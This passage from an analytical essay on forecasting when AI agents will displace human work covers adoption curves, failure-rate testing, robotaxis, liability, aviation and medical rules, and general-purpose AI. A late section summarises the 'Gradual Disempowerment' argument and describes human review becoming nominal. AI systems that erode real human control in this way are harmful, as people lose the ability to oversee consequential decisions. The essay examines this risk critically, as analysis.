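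Their own scores can't explain a gap that large. In 2027, the average Bay Area score is 0.38 for administrative jobs and 0.36 for healthcare practitioners. If a score of 0.38 meant a 9% fall in jobs, a score of 0.36 should have meant a similar fall. An ageing population and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are more plausible causes. To their credit, Gupta and Kumar made a testable prediction that the correlation would strengthen to below −0.15 in the May 2025 employment data.

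Even if the scores were right, converting them into job losses would need another assumption. About 580,000 people in the Bay Area work in the administrative, financial and legal occupations that cross the threshold by 2027. Gupta and Kumar suppose that 10%, 20% or 30% of them would lose their jobs within three years, or 58,000 to 174,000 people. They describe this conversion rate as the least certain number in the model.

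### GATE and the expert forecasts

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, by contrast represents in detail what AI can do and how much computation that takes, but includes little detail on how long buyers need to adopt it. In the model, investment in chips and software research increases the effective computation available for training, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Running AI on those tasks also takes computation, so the model divides chips between training new systems and running existing ones. It also moves workers to the tasks that AI can't yet do.

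In the basic version of GATE, firms use AI for a task without delay once it is capable and worthwhile, as far as the supply of chips allows. The date of automation therefore depends mostly on how much computation each share of tasks requires, which nobody has measured. GATE is more useful for working out the consequences of an assumed requirement, such as how much investment would be worthwhile, than for predicting when a particular firm will deploy agents.

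Expert forecasts include delays implicitly, because a forecaster who expects slow procurement gives a lower number. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public through its LEAP panel. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that most of the panel had expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. Going from 4% to 18% in five years implies a growth rate of about 0.33. Reaching 18% from 5.7% in the same time requires only 0.26, almost the same as the McKinsey rate that Gupta and Kumar treated as a lower bound. Todd's own forecast was 12% by 2027, which implies a growth rate of about 0.8 if he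 meant the start of that year, or 0.4 if he meant the end.

All of these forecasts are about assistance, so they could be right even if firms deployed hardly any agents.

Longer-range surveys are even less helpful on deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Most of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second date is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both dates. The date for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

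### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Tani's logistic curve for Japanese robots fitted the data almost perfectly but levelled off far too low. To see how that can happen, suppose a forecaster has five annual readings of agent adoption, from year 0 to year 4, and tries three logistic curves with different ceilings.

| Year | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
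| 1 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 6 | 22% | 27% | 29% |
| 8 | 27% | 42% | 53% |
| 10 | 29% | 52% | 75% |

For the first five readings, the curves stay within about a third of a percentage point of each other. Any real survey has larger errors than that, so the forecaster can't tell whether adoption will stop at 30% or reach every firm. The low curve grows slightly faster, which compensates for its lower ceiling (the growth rates are 0.64, 0.52 and 0.50).

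Before its midpoint, a logistic curve is close to exponential growth, which has no ceiling. How soon growth slows indicates where the ceiling is. In year 4, the lowest curve has reached only 43% of its ceiling, and its slowdown is still too small to see.

The same problem affects the Census figures. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% fits a growth rate of about 0.5 if every firm will eventually use AI. It fits a rate of about 1.4 equally well if only 30% ever do, in which case adoption is already past its midpoint and will soon level off.

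Studies of past forecasts have found this problem. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model to 12 innovations, adding later observations step by step. The estimated ceilings tended to be close to the adoption level in the last year of data. Each 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by roughly 5% and lowered the estimated strength of imitation by about 10%. The same thing happened with simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so the errors came from too little information, even when the model was right.

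Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam (1995) compared 17 growth curves on 25 telecommunications data series and found that complex curves generally forecast no better than simple ones such as the logistic. Rather than use a more complex curve, a forecaster does better to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the share of tasks on which an agent would save money, and use the adoption data only for the growth rate. The ceiling for agents may rise as the technology improves.

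### Jobs so far

Most firms report no effect from AI on employment. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, according to Tabarrok, 2.3% said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% said it was unchanged, almost the same as two years earlier. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Those executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

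Asking managers whether AI has changed total employment could miss the hires they skipped, because a manager who decides not to hire may well answer that employment is unchanged. PYMNTS's *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026) reports that small firms were 9.7 percentage points more likely to have skipped a full-time hire because of AI than to have laid someone off. Counting only layoffs would therefore understate displacement, as with bank tellers.

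If firms mainly reduce hiring, the effect should appear first among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) looked for this effect in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. Software developers and customer service representatives were among the hardest hit. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

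*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations. A 13% fall in that group's employment would then remove only about 0.2% of all jobs, which a study of average effects could easily miss. Denmark's labour market also differs from that of the United States, and the Danish data end before agents became common.

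Neither study settles how much of the American decline AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for some of these effects, but not for a general reluctance to train beginners when money is tight.

Call centres should be among the first places to show displacement, since much of the work is short, recorded conversations. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. If the number of calls stayed the same, a centre could then employ about 13% fewer people, even though the AI only assisted workers.

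Replacing the workers has been harder. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again. A forecaster who took the first announcement to mean that those jobs had been permanently replaced would have been wrong within about a year. The technology has improved a lot since then, and the recent rise in support departments' AI spending suggests that firms are trying again.

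### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened, and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most of the LEAP panel expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

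The errors in forecasts of AI use were much smaller. AI use reached 5.7% of work instead of the forecast 4%, which puts it about nine months ahead if adoption follows a logistic curve with the Census growth rate of 0.5. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. So people who badly underestimated AI's abilities were still roughly right about its economic effects, as a long adoption lag would produce.

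Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) finds similarly fast growth among nearly 20,000 AI businesses of various sizes, whose revenue through the payments company Stripe rose 103% in a year. Growth had slowed to an annual rate of about 80% by early November. But higher revenue, like a firm's larger computing bill, doesn't imply that agents have displaced workers.

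Todd scored few forecasts about deployment, and none of those he describes is about how much work agents do without direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes one that comes closer, Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and marks it missed. The ledger is anonymous and had settled only five forecasts by August 2026. Its verdict also depends on what counts as joining the workforce, since some organisations were already scaling agents that year.

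## Why deployment in consequential roles lags behind cost parity

An agent may be cheaper than a person for years before anyone lets it fly an airliner or prescribe medicine. Some obstacles cost money, so a forecaster can add them to the cost per accepted result. Others are bars, which would stop a firm from deploying the agent even if it were free. Falling prices shorten delays caused by costs but don't remove bars, so a forecaster who treats a bar as a cost could predict deployment decades too early.

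### Proving that failures are rare

If an agent fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials without a failure that an agent with failure rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

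| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 500 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 164 years |

Driving is near the bottom of this table. Driving in the United States causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the requirement to about 300 million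 miles, and lowering the confidence level to 50% cuts it to 67 million.

Good systems can easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If a death occurs, the test can continue, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and to 578 million after a second death. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, notes that models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all required billions of miles to confirm an improvement over human drivers.

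Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the first to drive this far. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, so they passed RAND's figure in early July. But at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars by the end of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Waymo caused neither crash. A regulator could reasonably exclude both deaths, but would then also have to exclude deaths in crashes involving blameless human drivers. If both deaths count and there are no others, the required distance rises to 578 million miles. At the 6 million miles a week that FutureSearch gives for late November, Waymo would reach that around the middle of 2027.

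Serious injuries are much easier to test than deaths because they are more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles on comparable streets, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough. Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, their rate is at most about a seventh of the human one. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used crash reports it must file with the federal regulator. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Still, a regulator who accepts serious injuries as a proxy for deaths can approve a car after about a twentieth of the driving needed to test deaths directly.

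Evidence gathered before road tests can also shorten them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, one researcher points out that no one would put a car on the road without good reason to think it safe, and that the useful question is how much road testing adds to that confidence. Suppose simulations and track tests make a regulator 90% sure that a car is ten times as safe as a human driver, with a 10% chance that it is only half as safe as one. About 36 million miles without a death would then raise the regulator's confidence from 90% to 95%. The weakness of this approach is that the regulator has to trust the initial 90% estimate.

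Proving that a self-driving car is safe takes money and time. At $2 a mile, 275 million miles cost $550 million, or 55 cents a ride if the company goes on to sell a billion rides. Spending more can't easily shorten the time, because a company can't send out thousands of unproven cars at once without putting the public at risk. Each change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier versions. Waymo's total covers several years of updates, so no single version has driven close to 275 million miles.

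### The spread of robotaxis

Google began work on driverless cars in 2009, and Waymo opened its first fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo grew slowly for another three years and then very quickly. The first two figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and the others from FutureSearch.

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
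| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

eWeek suggested that rides could reach a million a week by early 2026 if the growth rate held. The actual figure was less than half of that. The November figure is vague, and other measures show that Waymo is still growing. It now operates in 15 American cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. In California, rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 13% more than in June. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months that year, and July and August were weak.

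It isn't clear that robotaxis have reached cost parity. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, so the company drives 1.9 miles for each mile it can charge for. Its remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. The cost of a ride can't be worked out from that loss, because the division has other businesses and much of Waymo's spending pays for expansion. But a forecaster shouldn't treat Waymo's whole history as a delay after parity. Reliability problems probably held back the service until 2023, and since then the cost of running and expanding the fleet may have mattered as much.

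### Liability and insurance

Liability usually enters the formula as the expected loss from hidden errors. If drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles and each death costs the operator $10 million, the expected cost is 11 cents a mile. But juries can be much harsher on a company than on a careless driver. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed one person and badly injured another. If every death cost that much, a fleet as safe as human drivers would owe $2.65 a mile, roughly what a mile of ride-hailing costs a passenger. A fleet with a tenth of the death rate would owe 27 cents. So a company's agents may need to be much safer than the people they replace before their costs match.

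Liability can effectively rule out deployment for some buyers, even when an agent costs no more than a human. A doctor who lets an agent make a fatal mistake could lose the licence to practise, and no saving on paperwork would make up for that. A small firm can't credibly promise to pay damages larger than everything it owns.

Insurance can turn such a risk into a regular cost if insurers have enough claims data to price it. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers. Insurers can use figures like these to price a policy long before anyone can draw firm conclusions about deaths.

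Most agents have no such record. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion raises costs for a buyer that can carry the risk itself, but it can prevent deployment where the law requires cover, as California does when it requires driverless-car companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Firms that cannot deploy agents without a policy cannot generate the claims data that insurers need before offering one.

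### Laws that require a person

European law requires two pilots at the controls of every turbojet airliner, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Aircraft manufacturers proposed a modest change that would let one pilot fly the cruise while the other slept. EASA commissioned research into the idea in 2021 and reported in June 2025 that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two with current cockpits (AIN, 2025).

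EASA was concerned about fatigue, grogginess after waking, toilet breaks, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and how to detect that a lone pilot has become incapacitated. It found too little evidence that flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as flying with two, but it did not conclude that the practice is dangerous. That evidence would be very hard to get from flights alone. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a new arrangement is no worse would take more than 17 million flights without a fatal accident.

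EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" technology and prove it on flights that still have two pilots. Until the two-pilot rule changes, an airline that buys the equipment pays for it and for both pilots, so it has much less reason to buy. This lengthens the delay, and the cost formula can include the effect. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation in September 2026, but the two-pilot rule still prevents airlines from replacing a pilot. Unions want to keep the rule, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes a campaign that has brought in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers.

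Regulators can also withdraw permission. For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration let some pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the jets' certification required two pilots. It ended the exemption in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). An S-curve only rises, so it leaves out reversals like this.

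Rules that keep AI out of medical roles can be relaxed gradually. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The trial excludes controlled substances such as strong painkillers. It runs under a programme that lets the state suspend particular rules for a company it supervises. Renewals cost patients $4, far less than most doctor's appointments, so price was hardly the obstacle. Besides the state's permission, Doctronic needed an insurer willing to cover the system for malpractice.

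Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone. If they find no harmful errors, then by the 3/*p* rule they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.2% of renewals contain one. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would have to check 3,000. The 250 checks alone wouldn't justify much confidence, but Utah may have good reasons to accept them, since the patient already takes the drug, a doctor chose it, and a pharmacist still fills the prescription.

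A law that requires a person in a role can preserve the role while AI still reduces the hours of work in it. American rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so software can't do it alone at any price. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan, a trial with 80,000 women used AI to decide which scans needed both. Radiologists detected at least as many cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings, and a human still read every scan. A forecaster who assumed that requiring a human reader protects all the work would have missed this reduction, which is nearly half of what full automation could achieve.

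### Reorganising the work

Automating telephone exchanges took decades, and safety had little to do with the delay. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, and the first exchange to use one opened in Indiana the next year. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began replacing its operators in 1919 and converted its last manual local exchange in 1978.

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied why AT&T took so long to automate one task, connecting telephone calls. Operators did much more than plug in cables, and AT&T had built the rest of its business around them. Before a machine could connect calls, the company had to change its telephone numbers, billing and equipment, and teach customers to dial. Automatic switches were also profitable only in large markets at first, as a threshold model predicts. They spread to smaller places as they became cheaper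 and demand for calls grew.

Most of these changes cost money, so reorganisation acts as a set-up cost. But firms can't always speed it up by paying more, as they can when buying machines. AT&T needed engineers who had worked on earlier conversions, and could gain that experience only by converting exchanges. It converted over half the network between 1920 and 1940, but a city's exchange would typically change over in a single night, so adoption was much more abrupt for the operators than for the company. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labour market later were about as likely to have jobs as earlier entrants, since offices and restaurants hired more of them. However, many of the operators who lost their jobs had lower-paid work or none ten years later.

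Switching to driverless metros requires both reorganisation and the slow replacement of equipment. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France opened one in 1983. A metro has a closed track and often doors along the platform edge, so a driverless train is far easier to prove safe than a driverless car on a public street. Yet by 2018, according to the public transport association UITP, fully automated lines made up only about 7% of the world's metro network, or 1,026 kilometres in 42 cities. Their total length had grown by more than a quarter in the previous two years, and Chinese cities have since opened many more.

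New metro lines are much easier to automate than old ones. Paris opened its driverless Line 14 in 1998 but didn't finish converting Line 1, its oldest, until 2012. Line 4 followed around the start of 2024. Operators rarely scrap working trains and signals just to save drivers' wages. Suppose every line renews its equipment once every 35 years, with renewals evenly spaced across lines, and goes driverless when it does. Adoption then rises by just under 3% of lines a year and takes 28 years to go from 10% to 90%, even if driverless trains became cheaper for every line on the same day. This growth is linear, so a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the early years would wrongly predict an acceleration. Most AI agents run on computers that firms already own, so this kind of delay should be shorter for them, except where they need new vehicles, cockpits or medical equipment.

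### Public trust

Distrust acts as a cost when customers can choose. A robotaxi company can offer nervous passengers a lower fare, and those who still refuse can call a human driver. People's stated fears are a poor guide to how many will ride, because a minority of willing passengers can keep a few thousand cars in a city busy. In a 2025 AAA survey, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, but that same year Waymo more than tripled its annual rides, to 15 million (Waymo, 2026).

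Bystanders can't opt out of exposure to autonomous agents, so their distrust takes effect through politics and regulation, which can block deployment. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it found that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

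After Cruise's crash in San Francisco, Waymo kept its permits and grew rapidly in the same city. So the crash didn't destroy trust in driverless cars generally, and Cruise's conduct probably hurt it as much as its software did. Such events make forecasting hard because they can remove a leading supplier within weeks. Averaging the risk into a cost per mile would hide this.

### Does safety set the pace?

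In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that deployment will be slow where mistakes are serious. They argue that developers can't foresee every way a complex model will fail, so they have to learn from real use. When failures hurt people, each round of use can be only somewhat larger than the one before. AlphaZero took only hours to learn to play chess better than any human because it could lose millions of games harmlessly. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades. Regulation often enforces this limit on expansion, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to remain the norm in high-stakes uses.

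Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since simple models are easier to check. Complex models may also predict these outcomes hardly any better, in which case agencies had little to gain from them. The applications themselves have spread widely, so the list is better evidence of slow adoption of modern AI than of caution about automating serious decisions.

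Narayanan and Kapoor cite a dangerous failure in hospitals as a reason for slow diffusion, but it also shows that a tool can be widely deployed before anyone outside the company that made it has shown that it is reliable. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in real use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One cause was that the model had used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, though doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when independent researchers reported these failures in 2021.

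In high-frequency trading, too, automated traders had taken over much of the stock market by the time regulators tightened curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. Each firm had a reason to move early, because a firm that waited for proof would have lost business to faster rivals and still shared in the damage from any crash.

Governments also deploy automated systems too early when they expect to save money. From 2015 Australia used a system later known as Robodebt to estimate welfare recipients' incomes from annual averages and demand repayment of supposed overpayments. It removed much of the earlier human checking. The method was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. The system used simple arithmetic and made errors constantly, but for years the people told to repay had little power to stop it.

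The contrast with aviation suggests that who bears the loss matters at least as much as how serious the mistakes are. An airline that crashes a plane loses the plane, its passengers and probably much of its business, and the crash is widely reported. An agency that sends out wrong debt notices loses very little until a court intervenes. In the cost formula, *L* should therefore be the part of the loss that the deploying organisation expects to bear. When others bear most of it, the organisation reaches its own cost parity early and can deploy the agent before it is cheaper or better for society as a whole.

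*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants Narayanan and Kapoor's point that diffusion in safety-critical work is slow but objects that they use it to play down AI's impact. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that a very capable AI would carry over general skills to new fields and need much less practice in each, which would shorten the loop of use and correction. Regulators would still need evidence that the AI fails rarely, and the amount of evidence required by the 3/*p* rule doesn't depend on how quickly the AI learned.

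### Review in name only

A law that requires a human decision blocks automation only if a person actually makes the decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Under state laws, doctors are generally expected to review such decisions. Cigna disputed the account and described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine tests.

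If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review of a claim costs $25, while a nominal review of 1.2 seconds costs five cents. Both formally meet a requirement for human review, so a forecaster who read only the law would conclude that automation had not begun. Employment figures might not reveal it either, since the doctors would still be employed. A better test is how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the machine.

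Review can also decay unintentionally. If an agent makes one harmful error in 1,000 cases, a reviewer sees 999 good results for every bad one and soon has little reason to look closely. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, looked at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. When the reviewer bears the legal blame, a firm has less reason to make sure review works.

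Courts sometimes treat an automated output as the decision, even when a human formally decides. In December 2023, the European Union's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. EU data protection law restricts such decisions. Rulings like this can restore legal limits on automation, but usually years after the practice has spread.

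The gap between formal and real control is one reason to care when agents take over consequential roles. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. An official who refuses to sign an unjust order, or a doctor who insists on treating a patient, has influence because the institution can't function without them. As AI takes over such work, people could gradually lose that influence even if no AI ever seeks power, because each institution that keeps people in charge risks falling behind those that don't. Elections and courts might protect people's interests even when their labour is no longer needed, and the argument is hard to test until the change is well advanced. But if it is right, counting the people who still hold these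 jobs would greatly understate how much control they had lost.

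## Does the model survive general-purpose AI?

Industrial robots, bank machines and spreadsheets each did a narrow range of work, and none of them could help a firm install the next one. AI agents differ on both counts, so the earlier cases may be a poor guide to them. Most of the differences change the inputs to a cost-parity model but leave the model usable. The two exceptions are that new firms can spread a technology without any existing firm adopting it, and that people can react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong.

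### One model for many occupations

A new AI model can improve agents for translation, bookkeeping and legal research on the same day, whereas a better welding robot made no difference to bank tellers. If many occupations reach cost parity together, the spread of break-even points is narrower than the historical cases suggest, and adoption across the economy will be faster. Displacement could also be worse. When AT&T automated its exchanges, young women found work in offices and restaurants, but finding other work would be harder if agents were taking over office work too.

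Esposito and Zhang simulated an improvement that gets 50% more out of each unit of computation and makes new products easier to start. In the version where established firms need time to increase their sales, paid hours fall 4.6% immediately if the whole gain in computing efficiency arrives at once. If that gain arrives over about seven years, hours never fall by more than 0.23%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the gap between them is a good reason to ask how quickly agents improve.

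*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence. The MIT group, which includes Neil Thompson, began with the 18,786 tasks in the O\*NET database and used GPT-4 to pick out 11,768 where a language model might cut completion time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

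American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,800 ratings.

| Quality, without edits | All models tested | Projection for leading models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
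| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. It rose at a similar pace, 8 to 10 percentage points a year, for tasks that take from five minutes to 24 hours. Task length also affected success much less than in METR's tests. If models succeeded at 60% of tasks of a given length, they succeeded at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, that second figure would have been 34%.

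METR's results suggest that agents start succeeding at tasks of a given length fairly suddenly, while the MIT results suggest that success rises gradually at nearly every length. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason is that METR's software tasks have more clear-cut answers. The format of the MIT test may also have contributed. A 700-word reply can hold only a small part of a 20-hour job, and raters may have accepted a good outline of work that an agent couldn't have finished. Real jobs require agents to find information and use software, and the best agent succeeded only about one time in six on the freelance projects that require this.

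Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured what models can do, not what firms use. They also treat the 2030 projections as an upper bound, because growth in computation may slow.

Adoption could be rapid even if agents improve gradually, because many tasks could have similar break-even points. As with the freelance projects, an agent that tries each task once and leaves its failures to a person saves money only above a break-even success rate. If the pace above continued, success on 90-minute tasks would reach 80% in early 2027, 90% in 2029 and 99% in 2036. Tasks with break-even rates spread between 60% and 99% would then reach parity over about 12 years. But if most of them had break-even rates between 70% and 80%, those tasks would all reach parity within 18 months.

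A forecaster can account for general-purpose AI within the threshold model by applying the same rate of improvement to every occupation and estimating how far apart their break-even points are. That distance depends largely on review time and the cost of errors, which differ greatly between occupations. Mertens and colleagues have measured success on thousands of tasks, but nobody has measured review time or the cost of errors at that scale.

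### A product that improves as it spreads

An S-curve levels off at a ceiling, but the ceiling for agents rises whenever a better model makes them worth using for more tasks. One proposed solution is to add several S-curves together, one for each wave of technology. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, scores a company's use of AI on a ten-point scale and models its progress as the sum of three logistic curves:

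score(*t*) = Σ *L*ᵢ/(1 + e^(−*k*ᵢ(*t* − *t*ᵢ)))

Each wave has its own height *L*, speed *k* and midpoint *t*. Generative AI is the second wave and agents are the third. As AI improves, a further multiplier raises the heights and makes the midpoints earlier, with the largest effect on the height of the third wave.

The idea is sensible, since tractors also spread in stages as they became more versatile. But the three curves need nine numbers, plus more for the multiplier, and Barr had to assume many of them. In the main test, scores for ten companies had a rank correlation of 0.82 with later changes in their profit margins, but this is weak evidence about whether the waves arrive when predicted.

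Adding logistic curves to a model nearly always improves its fit to past data, because each one can match another bump, but it doesn't help predict the next wave, for which there is no data yet. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. It concludes that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. Any finite sum of logistic curves levels off after its last wave, so this method would have predicted an eventual slowdown whatever the data looked like.

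A similar forecast has already failed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. It fitted the horizons far better than METR's exponential curve and put the turning point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. (METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so the comparison favoured the S-curve.)

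A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best time horizons around June 2025 were between 1.5 hours (o3) and 2.25 hours (GPT-5), so a turning point then implies a ceiling of 3 to 4.5 hours. Recent models handle tasks that take a person about a work week. METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours, but even 16 hours is more than three times the highest implied ceiling.

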